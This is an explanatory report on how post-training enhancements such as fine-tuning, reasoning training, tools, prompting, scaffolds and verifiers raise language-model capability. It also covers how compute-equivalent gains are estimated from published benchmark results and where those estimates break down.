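# How much AI capability comes from improvements made after pretraining

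## What counts as an improvement after pretraining

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text in response. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a developer sets by training. Most of this training usually happens in one long run called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text. Much of what people now use AI for depends on later work. The developer trains the model further on smaller sets of data, and then developers and users add instructions, tools and other software. A post-training enhancement ("enhancement" for short) is any technique applied after pretraining to make the model perform better, whether or not it changes the weights.

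The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, concludes that since January 2025 AI progress has come increasingly from post-training techniques and from extra computation at the time of use. Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and bigger training runs. The shift is hard to quantify, partly because people define "post-training" differently.

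### From pretraining to a working product

Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but mostly continues whatever text it receives, so it may well respond to a question by writing more questions.

Fine-tuning, further training on a smaller, chosen set of data, turns the base model into one that gives useful responses. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and training makes the well-rated ones more likely. When the ratings are based on people's rankings of answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

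Reasoning training is mainly reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics with a known answer or code with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, and the training rewards the attempts that succeed. Over many rounds, the model learns to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A reasoning model therefore needs more computation each time someone uses it, in addition to the computation used for the extra training.

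The stages often repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes the published recipe for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made reasoning training famous. DeepSeek began with a small round of supervised fine-tuning on long worked solutions, then used large-scale reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned again on the resulting model's best outputs and finished with more reinforcement learning. *Rufus-Air* (2026), another openly published recipe, has eight stages, three of which train the model to use tools in particular settings such as coding or web search.

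The developer now has a finished model, but not yet a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The additions that matter most here are the prompt, tools and the scaffold. The prompt is the text the model receives, including standing instructions that the user may never see. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a calculator or a web browser. The model writes a request, other software carries it out, and the result is added to the model's input. The scaffold is the software that builds the prompts, runs the tools, manages memory and determines when to stop. An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps inside a scaffold.

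### Two meanings of "post-training"

AI laboratories mostly use "post-training" to mean only the later stages of training a model's weights, but they don't agree on where those stages begin. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of two models, divides post-training into "mid-training" on about 60 billion tokens (short pieces of text), supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, puts mid-training before post-training, and its developers introduced data on agent tasks during mid-training. The same kind of data can therefore count as post-training at one laboratory but not at another, so a laboratory's "gain from post-training" depends on where it defines post-training as starting.

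The broad meaning also includes prompts, tools and scaffolds. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term "post-training enhancements" in this sense. Bengio and colleagues use both meanings. When they describe how developers build a model, post-training means fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but in their summary of recent progress it also includes letting a model use more computing power when it generates an output. The broad meaning is more useful for judging what people can get out of a model, because a better prompt can raise performance on a task just as more training can.

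### Five types, and a later arrival

Davidson and colleagues sorted the enhancements they found into five types.

Tool enhancements teach a model to use outside programs. Toolformer, a fairly small model for its time, learned through fine-tuning to call tools including a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, so it could pass a sum to the calculator instead of guessing the result.

Prompting enhancements change only the input text. A user can put a few solved examples before the question, or use chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to reason step by step before answering.

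Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise a model's work. AutoGPT, an early agent, prompted GPT-4 to break a goal into sub-tasks, put them in order, store them in memory and carry them out in a loop.

With solution choice, the model generates several answers and some procedure picks one. The simplest procedure is a majority vote. If fifty attempts at a problem end in "5" and twenty end in "4", the system submits "5". A vote only works where answers can match, so it suits arithmetic better than essays. Best-of-n sampling generates *n* candidates and submits the one that another model scores highest. If the scoring model is trained to judge whether a solution is correct, it is called a verifier.

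Data enhancements provide more or better data for fine-tuning. Google researchers made Minerva, a mathematics model, by fine-tuning an existing model on scientific papers. Their improved cleaning procedure kept the mathematical notation that standard text cleaning often removes. Davidson and colleagues also count RLHF as a data enhancement because it relies on human demonstrations and comparisons.

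The survey acknowledges that the types overlap. For example, many scaffolds also generate several candidates and choose among them, and Toolformer needed fine-tuning data before it could use any tool.

Reasoning training became prominent only after the survey, and it makes more sense to count it as a sixth type of enhancement. It could also be classified under "data", where the survey puts the most similar method it covers. In that method, a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a Python interpreter checked the solutions, and the model then trained on the correct ones. But reasoning training also teaches the model to do the step-by-step reasoning that users previously had to prompt for, and it increases the compute used for each answer, which the survey's data enhancements generally did not.

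### Changes to the weights, and who pays when

Another way to divide enhancements is by whether they change the model itself. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, explains that fine-tuning a model to follow instructions changes its weights, whereas learning from examples in the prompt does not. Changing the weights requires access to them, or a developer who offers fine-tuning as a service, while anyone who can send text to a model can try a new prompt.

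The five types do not fit neatly into this division. Toolformer learned to use tools through changes to its weights, but a model that can already call tools can often use a new one from a description in its prompt. Adding a verifier does not change the answering model, but the verifier itself needs training.

Costs divide in a similar way. The one-time cost of putting an enhancement in place is mostly computation for fine-tuning. The per-use cost is the extra computation each time the model runs. Davidson and colleagues estimated both from published papers, giving the one-time cost as a share of pretraining compute and the per-use cost as a multiple of the cost of running the model without the enhancement.

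| Enhancement | Type | Changes the answering model's weights? | One-time cost | Computation per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Yes | about 0.1% | 1× |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Prompting | No | none | up to 10× |
| LATS, an agent that explores many attempts as a tree | Scaffolding | No | none | about 80× |
| Verifier rating 100 candidates | Solution choice | No, but needs a second trained model | about 0.05% | 200× |
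| Minerva's fine-tuning | Data | Yes | about 10% | 1× |

The verifier's 200× is consistent with generating 100 solutions and rating each one. These rough estimates cover computation but not human labour, which can be considerable. One verifier in the survey needed people to label 800,000 reasoning steps.

Which cost matters more depends on the purpose. A hundredfold increase in the cost of running a model matters a great deal to a company that answers millions of questions a day, but very little to someone who only wants to show once that the model can do a task, because a single run is so cheap compared with pretraining.

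### What a benchmark score measures

Claims about any of these gains nearly always rest on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a method for grading the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls each attempt at a task a trial and the logic that scores the attempt a grader. The usual headline score is the percentage of tasks passed.

Even that simple figure depends on how trials are counted, because the same model can pass a task on one trial and fail it on the next. If a model succeeds on 75% of trials, and the trials are independent, it will succeed at least once in three trials about 98% of the time and on all three about 42% of the time.

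Comparing scores across benchmarks is even harder. Some benchmarks do not use percentages. Tests of text prediction, for example, often report perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Even when two benchmarks both use percentages, a one-point gain means different things on each, because a score rises only when a system passes tasks it used to fail. If most of the tasks are far too easy or far too hard, a real difference in ability barely changes the score.

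A ten-point gain on one benchmark is not necessarily the same amount of progress as a ten-point gain on another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) has 642 software tasks, including a "Hard" subset of 51 picked largely because several families of models had failed them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 96.9% of the full set and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash passed 94.9%, a gap of two percentage points. On the Hard subset they scored 90.2% and 58.8%, a gap of 31 points. The gap on the full set was small because the two systems scored about the same on the other 591 tasks. This problem with comparing scores led Davidson and colleagues to convert gains into a common unit, the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect.

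### One bug, several scores

A benchmark score depends on many choices, as a single task shows. The `kernS` function in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, used to crash on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code used a variable before giving it a value. Fixing this bug is one of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the system under test receives the bug report and the code, and has to edit the code. The grader then runs tests that the system never sees. Some of them failed before the human fix and should now pass, and the others passed before it and should still pass.

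A bare model given only the bug report cannot repair the code because it cannot see it. Someone has to choose which files to show it, and that choice already lies outside the model. Early results without an agent scaffold were poor. In *SWE-bench* (2023), which introduced the original, larger benchmark, GPT-4 fixed 1.7% of the problems and Claude 2 fixed 4.8%.

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Putting It All into Context*, tried several ways of using one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, on SWE-bench Verified. They first put as much of the code as would fit into the prompt and asked for a fix. On a random sample of 100 tasks, the model solved 32% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step and 9% when it didn't, a gap too large to put down to chance. For the SymPy bug, such reasoning would mean finding `kernS` and working out how the variable comes to have no value before writing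 the repair.

With solution selection added, the model wrote eight patches for each task, and the system chose one using its own tests and a majority vote. This solved 38.0% of the full 500 tasks. At least one of the eight patches was correct for 46.2% of the tasks, so perfect selection would have added about eight percentage points from the same outputs.

An agent would approach the SymPy bug more like a programmer, running the failing line, reading the error, editing the file and trying again. Yet when Jiang and colleagues placed Gemini 1.5 Pro in CodeAct, an agent scaffold that works this way, it solved only 18.8% of tasks. In Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps and was designed around other companies' models, Gemini solved 11.0% at first and 32.0% after they fixed the errors Agentless made in reading Gemini's output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead did better in CodeAct, solving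 58.0% against 45.2% in Agentless. The comparison is not entirely even, because Jiang and colleagues developed their own prompts on Gemini and left CodeAct largely at its defaults. Their method also cost more, at about $2.60 a task against $0.87 for CodeAct and $0.25 for Agentless.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored between 9% and 38% at fixing bugs, depending on the setup, and none of these scores is obviously the model's "own". The maintainers of SWE-bench publish a table meant to compare language models directly, but they still have to run each model in a small agent loop. Anthropic describes testing an agent as testing "the harness and the model working together", where harness is another word for scaffold.

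These percentages are out of date. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advises against using the benchmark because of contamination, meaning that its problems have appeared in training data. On the newer SWE-Bench Pro V2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks. Dan and colleagues tested different scaffolds with three models on that benchmark. The choice of scaffold changed the score by less than two points for two of the models and by 7.5 points for the third, but scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. Dan and colleagues still report every result for a "system", which they define as a model together with its scaffold and its effort setting, which controls how much reasoning the model does.

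## Compute-equivalent gain and how it is calculated

The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It is a reasonable common unit because models trained with more compute do better on most tasks, and the improvement tends to follow regular curves. If a new prompt lets a model score as well on a benchmark as a model trained with five times the compute but without the prompt, the prompt has a CEG of 5 on that benchmark.

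Davidson and colleagues calculate it in four steps:

1. Take a model trained with compute C and measure its score, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score, q, of a model trained with the same C that has the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute at which a model without the enhancement would score q.
4. Divide: CEG = C′/C.

The definition assumes that developers trained every model compute-optimally, meaning with the mix of model size and data that performs best for a given amount of compute. It also assumes that the extra compute goes into additional ordinary pretraining. If it went into data chosen for the task, the calculation would compare one enhancement with another. The result applies to only one family of models, since families differ in how much they gain from compute.

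C′ is hard to measure directly because doing so would mean training a much larger model just to see how it scores. Most published estimates therefore rely on existing models.

### A bound from two models

The simplest method requires only a small enhanced model that outperforms a larger one without the enhancement. Minerva, the mathematics model mentioned earlier, is an example. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned three sizes of PaLM, Google's general language model, and tested them all on MATH, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

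| Parameters (weights) | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The smallest Minerva model scored higher on MATH than the largest PaLM model. Google trained all three PaLM models on the same amount of text, so their training compute is proportional to their size, and the largest took about 67 times as much as the smallest. Fine-tuning the smallest model raised its MATH score more than this increase in compute did, so the CEG of the fine-tuning on MATH is greater than 67.

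This method doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the curve between compute and score, but the bound can't exceed the compute gap between existing models. Majority voting nearly doubles the small Minerva's score, yet the bound stays at "greater than 67" because there is no larger PaLM to compare it with.

The same reasoning can give an upper limit. On GSM8k, a set of easier word problems, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 52.4%, slightly below the largest PaLM's 56.5%. That PaLM used about nine times as much compute, so Minerva's CEG on GSM8k is below about 9.

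When several pairs of models qualify, Davidson and colleagues usually keep the one that gives the highest bound. That is the right choice if the CEG is the same at every scale. If the CEG varies with scale, they are choosing the scale at which the enhancement looks best.

### Fitting a straight line

With scores for plain models of several sizes, one can fit a curve and read C′ from it. The simplest is the log-linear curve, on which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points:

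score = a + b·log₁₀(C)

If a tenfold increase in compute adds b points, an enhancement that adds g points has a CEG of 10^(g/b). Equivalently, if multiplying compute by k adds D points, the CEG is k^(g/D).

Davidson and colleagues used this to estimate the gain from a better way of training verifiers, the models that judge whether a solution is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an OpenAI paper, provided the data by comparing two training methods. In outcome supervision, a verifier learns from whether the whole solution is right, which usually means checking the final answer. In process supervision, it learns from a judgement on each step, which also shows where the reasoning went wrong.

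Lightman and colleagues ran the comparison at two scales. The small base models had roughly 200 times less pretraining compute than GPT-4, the base for the large ones. With outcome supervision, the small system solved about 52% of the test problems and the large one about 72%, so 200 times the compute added 20 points. Switching the small system to process supervision added about 8 points. The CEG is therefore

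200^(8/20) = 200^0.4 ≈ 8.

Each further point on a log-linear curve takes more compute than the one before, so although eight points is two-fifths of twenty, the answer is not two-fifths of 200.

For the same reason, small errors in the scores change the CEG a lot. A gain of 6 points would have given a CEG of about 5, and a gain of 10 points about 14. The line is also drawn through only two scores, so the data can't show whether it is straight. Davidson and colleagues' general method requires at least three.

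Human labels were too expensive to collect for the small-scale tests, so Lightman and colleagues used their large process-supervised verifier to label the steps. The small system's 8-point gain therefore depended partly on a model with 200 times its compute.

### How the line fails on Minerva

The log-linear method gives much stranger results for Minerva. A straight line through PaLM's three scores on MATH rises by only about 4 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The smallest Minerva scored almost 13 points above that line, which corresponds to 3.2 tenfold increases, or a factor of roughly 1,600. Davidson and colleagues' fit gives 1,700. With majority voting, the same model scored 24 points above the line, which corresponds to six tenfold increases, and their fit gives a factor of 1,200,000.

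The usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training text puts the smallest PaLM's training compute at about 4 × 10²² FLOP. A plain PaLM would need about 4.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to match Minerva with majority voting, more than 2,000 times the common estimate for GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues call some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the log-linear curve is the wrong shape.

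The scores support that suspicion. PaLM gained 2.9 points between the small and middle sizes and 4.4 between the middle and large ones, though compute rose by a similar multiple each time. The curve was bending upwards, as expected on a hard benchmark where the models had only just started to get anything right. A straight line misses this bend, and the error carries over when the line is extended far beyond the largest model.

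Results on an easier benchmark confirm that the baseline causes the problem. On MMLU-STEM, a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics, fine-tuning raised the smallest model's score by 13.6 points, slightly more than the 12.6 points it gained on MATH. But the baseline, PaLM, improved quickly with scale on MMLU-STEM, from 22.0% to 58.7%, and the fitted CEG is 5.

### Fitting an S-shaped curve

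A percentage score can't go below 0 or above 100, so over a wide enough range it has to flatten at both ends. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, allows for this. One common form is

score = A / (1 + (M/C)^B)

where A is the highest score the curve can reach, M is the compute at which the score is half of A, and B sets how steep the curve is. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses a sigmoid to relate pass rates to the compute spent on reinforcement learning, because it gave more stable fits than the power laws usual in pretraining research.

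Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) from reasoning training. Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, first fits a sigmoid curve to the pretraining compute and scores of one developer's models. It then uses the curve to find the pretraining compute that corresponds to a reasoning model's score, and divides this by the compute of the model's non-reasoning counterpart. With this method, Epoch estimated that the gain from early reasoning training was around tenfold.

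For Minerva, the CEG depends heavily on the choice of curve. A sigmoid with its ceiling at 100%, fitted to the same three PaLM scores on MATH, gives a CEG of about 200 for fine-tuning and about 1,000 with majority voting. The straight line gave 1,200,000 with majority voting, over a thousand times as much. The sigmoid's figures aren't reliable either, because three low scores aren't enough to determine the rest of the curve, but they show how much the 1,200,000 depends on assuming a straight line.

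Sigmoids also cause problems near their ends. Suppose A is 100 and B is 0.5. Going from 50% to 54% then takes 1.4 times the compute, while going from 95% to 99% takes 27 times. A few wrongly graded questions near the top of a benchmark could therefore change the CEG severalfold. If an enhanced model scores above the fitted ceiling, the method can't produce a CEG.

Newer models in a family also usually have better algorithms and data than older ones. Fitting a curve across generations counts those improvements as effects of compute, which makes extra compute look more effective than it is. Epoch AI points out that this can make the estimated CEG of reasoning training too low.

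### Extra compute needed or compute saved

So far the CEG has meant how much more compute a model without the enhancement would need to match one with it. It could equally mean how much compute the enhancement saves at the same score. The two definitions give the same number only if the enhancement is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale.

Suppose a plain model scores 10·log₁₀(C) and an enhanced one scores 12·log₁₀(C), where C is compute in arbitrary units. At C = 1,000, the plain model scores 30 and the enhanced model scores 36. To score 36, the plain model needs C = 10^3.6, or about 3,981, which is about 4.0 times as much compute. To score 30, the enhanced model needs C = 10^2.5, or about 316, which reduces compute by a factor of about 3.2.

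| Compute C | Plain score | Enhanced score | Extra compute needed | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 36 | 4.0× | 3.2× |
| 1,000,000 | 60 | 72 | 15.8× | 10× |

Both figures grow with scale, and the gap between them widens. If the enhancement had added 6 points at every scale, both figures would have stayed at 4.0.

Published work uses both meanings. Davidson and colleagues use extra compute needed, but note that compute saved would be equally valid. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) uses compute saved, so a CEG of 2 means getting the same result with half the compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) also use compute saved, but they treat the CEG as a function of compute, so a single multiplier is only its value at one scale.

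Their experiments show why that matters. They trained small language models of two designs, the older LSTM and the Transformer that replaced it, and compared the compute each needed to reach a given prediction error. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute at a lenient target and 29 times less at a stricter target, which takes more compute to reach. This was a change to pretraining, but the same arithmetic applies to later improvements, and a prompt that helps large models more than small ones raises the same problem.

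The choice of baseline can matter just as much. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same improved Transformer. The multiplier keeps growing along the series when the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at about 2 when it is an ordinary Transformer.

### Cases the multiplier handles badly

A high CEG can mean that an enhancement is very good, or that extra compute barely raises the score on that benchmark. On a log-linear curve, halving the slope squares the CEG for the same score gain, so a CEG of 100 becomes 10,000. If the baseline curve is completely flat, C′ doesn't exist because no amount of extra compute would match the enhanced score.

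The CEG formula gives meaningless results when baseline accuracy falls as models get larger. Davidson and colleagues found this when they looked at chain-of-thought prompting on AQuA, a set of algebra questions. Without the prompting, the 175-billion-parameter model did worse than the 52-billion-parameter one. The formula produced a CEG of 0.05, which would mean that the prompting was equivalent to cutting training compute by 95%. In fact, it raised the larger model's accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

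A more basic problem is that CEG can be undefined for agents. No amount of extra training compute would let a bare model fix the SymPy bug from the bug report alone, so there is no C′ to compare an agent with. Davidson and colleagues therefore give no CEG for many scaffolds. They suggest comparing one agent with another, which is more sensible, but the result then depends on which simpler agent is the baseline.

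Many of the available models, including PaLM, were also not trained compute-optimally. All three sizes of PaLM were trained on 780 billion tokens, which is nearly 100 tokens per parameter for the smallest and fewer than 1.5 for the largest. A common recommendation, which Gundlach and colleagues follow in some of their tests, is about 20. The largest PaLM was badly undertrained for its size and scored lower than a better-balanced model could have with the same compute. This understates the benefit of extra compute and so inflates the enhancement's CEG. For chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM's scores gave CEGs of around 9 on several benchmarks. Newer and probably better-trained models gave CEGs between 1.2 and 2 on seven other datasets, but those tasks were also less mathematical, which may explain part of the drop.

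Gains also differ in how widely they apply. More pretraining helps with most things a language model does, whereas a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Toolformer, the model that learned to call several tools, had a CEG above 20 on some benchmarks but no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. A model with a CEG of 20 on a mathematics test is therefore not equivalent overall to one trained with 20 times the compute. Researchers also tend to publish the benchmarks on which their method does well, so the published figures probably overstate the gain a user would see on other tasks.

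Finally, the CEG leaves out inference compute, the computation needed each time the model runs. The smallest Minerva model generated 256 answers to each MATH problem for its majority vote, and the 1,200,000 figure excludes the compute this took. Two enhancements with the same CEG can differ a hundredfold in the inference compute they need.

### Effective compute

Researchers often multiply training compute by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data, and call the result effective compute. A model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods five times as efficient as an earlier standard, has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP relative to that standard. Researchers use effective compute mostly to describe software progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of capability, but the calculation can also include a CEG.

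Calculating effective compute as a product assumes that a better method reduces the compute needed to reach every level of capability by the same factor, as Epoch AI explains in an essay on software progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from many benchmarks at once, makes this assumption in its main model. It also describes the alternative, in which an innovation makes capability rise faster with compute. The multiplier then depends on scale, so effective compute has no single value until someone chooses the scale at which to measure the multiplier.

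*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to argue that the simple product is the wrong model, because past improvements have mostly favoured large training runs. It describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while compute keeps growing. It also offers a less pessimistic explanation. Developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, and they might find different methods under a fixed budget.

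The idea also fails for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold. But using thirty times more compute on the same method wouldn't necessarily produce a model far better than BERT, since there would be no better teacher to learn from.

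### What a tenfold gain would mean

Even with a perfectly measured multiplier, we would know little about what new things a model could do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tries to translate the multiplier into human terms in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* For AI systems that already match top human experts, Redwood guesses that each further tenfold increase in effective compute could allow three times as many copies to run at once, make them 1.25 times as fast, and improve their ability by about 1.2 standard deviations within a profession. One standard deviation is the distance from the median professional to about the 84th percentile.

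Redwood Research bases its estimate of ability partly on exams. GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 by 0.5 standard deviations on the SAT, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, and Redwood estimates that it had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. Later OpenAI reasoning models also improved by about one standard deviation per generation on programming and mathematics contests, and each generation may have used ten times as much reinforcement learning as the last. Other comparisons give higher estimates. The correlation between human brain size and IQ suggests 2 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase, though Redwood gives that less weight. It describes its final figure as a bit above one standard deviation per tenfold increase, with huge error bars.

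This conversion applies to a general gain in efficiency, but not to a CEG of 10 on a single benchmark. A majority vote over 100 answers may raise a mathematics score as much as training with ten times the compute would, but each final answer then takes about 100 times as much compute to produce, so fewer copies of the model can run on the same hardware. Voting may also do nothing for the model's writing.

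### When the number can be trusted

The best evidence would come from an experiment designed to measure CEG. Davidson and colleagues recommend training one family of models compute-optimally, testing it with and without the enhancement, and choosing the benchmarks in advance. Josephson and colleagues did something close to this for pretraining methods, using a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three improvements together gave a CEG of about 3.5. They compared prediction error on ordinary text, which avoids the floor and ceiling of a percentage score. But they tested only one small model size and no post-training methods, so their result is weak evidence about large models or the enhancements discussed here.

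When no such experiment exists, the estimate is more reliable if C′ falls within the range of compute of plain models that have been tested. Outside that range, the estimate depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Gundlach and colleagues extended their small-scale results to the much larger training runs of 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. Changing the difference in slope between their two designs by 25% in either direction gave totals from 485 to 35,860 times.

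The score should also come from a part of the benchmark where plain models are still improving steadily with compute. Anyone reporting the figure should state the baseline, the scale, the inference compute, and whether the figure means extra compute needed or compute saved. A CEG of 5 that meets these conditions is a useful measurement for one task and one family of models.

Few published figures meet all of these conditions. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in their individual estimates but think that many rough estimates together are still informative. That is reasonable for random errors, but averaging won't remove errors that the estimates share. Undertrained large models and selective reporting push the figures up, while lower bounds push them down, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

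## Gains recalculated from published papers

Davidson and colleagues made the broadest attempt to estimate the CEG of individual enhancements. Their 2023 survey analyses fourteen techniques in detail, using data from the papers that introduced them rather than new experiments. They mostly set bounds on the CEG by comparing pairs of models.

Most of the models in those papers date from between 2020, when OpenAI published GPT-3, and 2023, when it released GPT-4, so the results should be read as a record of past gains. Developers now build some of the techniques into every chatbot. RLHF was already standard when the survey came out, so developers can't expect adding it to a current chatbot to bring the gain it brought to GPT-3.

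In their survey, Davidson and colleagues compared each technique with the strongest baseline in the paper that didn't use it, which lowers the CEG. If a paper tried several amounts of fine-tuning data, they used the largest, which usually raises the CEG. They also had to use some judgement in choosing benchmarks, and reported only those they thought most representative of the real gain.

| Enhancement | What it adds | CEG | One-time cost (share of pretraining compute) | Computation per use |
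|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calculator, search and other tools | >20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| WebGPT | A web browser | >13 on open-ended questions | 0.01% | 1× |
| RETRO | Retrieval of similar text | >43 on one text-prediction dataset, less on others | <3.3% | <1.1× |
| Few-shot prompting | Solved examples in the prompt | >26 on SuperGLUE, less elsewhere | none | 5–50× |
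| Chain of thought | Step-by-step reasoning | >9 on many benchmarks | none | 10× |
| LATS | An agent that searches a tree of attempts | >10 on HumanEval | none | 80× |
| Verifier | A second model that rates 100 solutions | >26 on GSM8k | 0.05% | 200× |
| Orca | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | 1× |
| Self-generated data | Fine-tuning on the model's own checked code | >22 on a coding benchmark | 0.04% | 1× |
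| InstructGPT | Human demonstrations and RLHF | >3,900 on following instructions, >130 on some language tasks, none on many others | 0.3% | 1× |

Most of the CEGs in the survey are above 5, and many are above 20. The subtitle of the web summary by Davidson and colleagues gives the range as 5 to 20 times the training compute, while its list of results gives 5 to 30 times "for relevant benchmarks". That qualification matters because each technique was scored on tasks that its inventors expected it to help with.

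### Toolformer against GPT-3

Toolformer is a fine-tuned version of GPT-J, an open model with about 6 billion parameters. Pretraining GPT-J took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and pretraining GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, *Toolformer* (2023) reports 40.4% for the small model with its tools and 14.0% for GPT-3 without any. The small model won, so the CEG is greater than the ratio of the two amounts of compute:

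3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20.7.

The fine-tuning took less than a thousandth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-J. It ran for 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in all. At six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Part of the arithmetic gain did not come from using the calculator. With tool calls disabled, Toolformer still solved 14.8% of ASDiv, about the same as GPT-3 and twice GPT-J's 7.5%. Its developers suspect that fine-tuning on many examples of calculator calls had taught the model some arithmetic. GPT-3 was also a weak baseline because it was given no solved examples, it had not been trained to follow instructions, and the grader took the first number it wrote as its answer. The developers chose this setting to see whether Toolformer would pick the right tool on its own, but people who used GPT-3 for arithmetic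 could have put solved examples in the prompt.

### A small model with a verifier

The comparison behind the verifier's figure is cleaner. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) fine-tuned two sizes of GPT-3 on 7,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8k. To build a verifier, they had a fine-tuned model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict those marks. The verifier then chose among 100 solutions to each test problem.

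The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outscored the 175-billion-parameter model that was only fine-tuned. Cobbe and colleagues described the gain as similar to a 30-fold increase in model size. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 26 comes from the same comparison and differs only because of rounding: the smaller model has 6.7 billion parameters, and 175/6.7 ≈ 26. Training compute is proportional to model size here because OpenAI trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens.

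Both models came from one family, were trained on the same problems and could use a calculator. The CEG of more than 26 is therefore the gain from adding a verifier to a fine-tuned model with a calculator, not the gain over a bare model. The gain also depends on the amount of training data. Cobbe and colleagues found no benefit from verifiers with small sets of problems, probably because the verifiers memorised the answers before they learned to recognise correct reasoning.

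The small system improved as it sampled more solutions, up to about 400, and then got worse, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Even at 100 solutions, its 200 runs per problem take nearly eight times the computation of a single answer from the 175-billion-parameter model.

### Different gains on different tasks

The next table shows percentage scores on one benchmark for each kind of task Toolformer's developers tested it on. OPT is an open model from Meta with 66 billion parameters, trained with about seven times as much compute as GPT-J.

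| Task | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer | OPT | GPT-3 | CEG in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 | >20 |
| Facts (T-REx) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 | >20 |
| Dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 | >20 |
| General questions (Natural Questions) | 12.8 | 12.6 | 17.7 | 11.4 | 22.6 | >7 |
| Questions in German (MLQA) | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 | no gain |

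Toolformer's gains were mostly larger where the tool was better. A calculator is always right, and Toolformer used it on 98% of the arithmetic problems. The search engine often returned pages that didn't match the question, and Toolformer could not rephrase a failed search. The translator helped in German, but fine-tuning had hurt the model's German by more, so Toolformer still scored below plain GPT-J.

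The CEG means very little for Dateset, which contains questions such as what day of the week it was 30 days ago. The answers depend on today's date, which a model can't get from pretraining, so no amount of extra pretraining would match a calendar tool.

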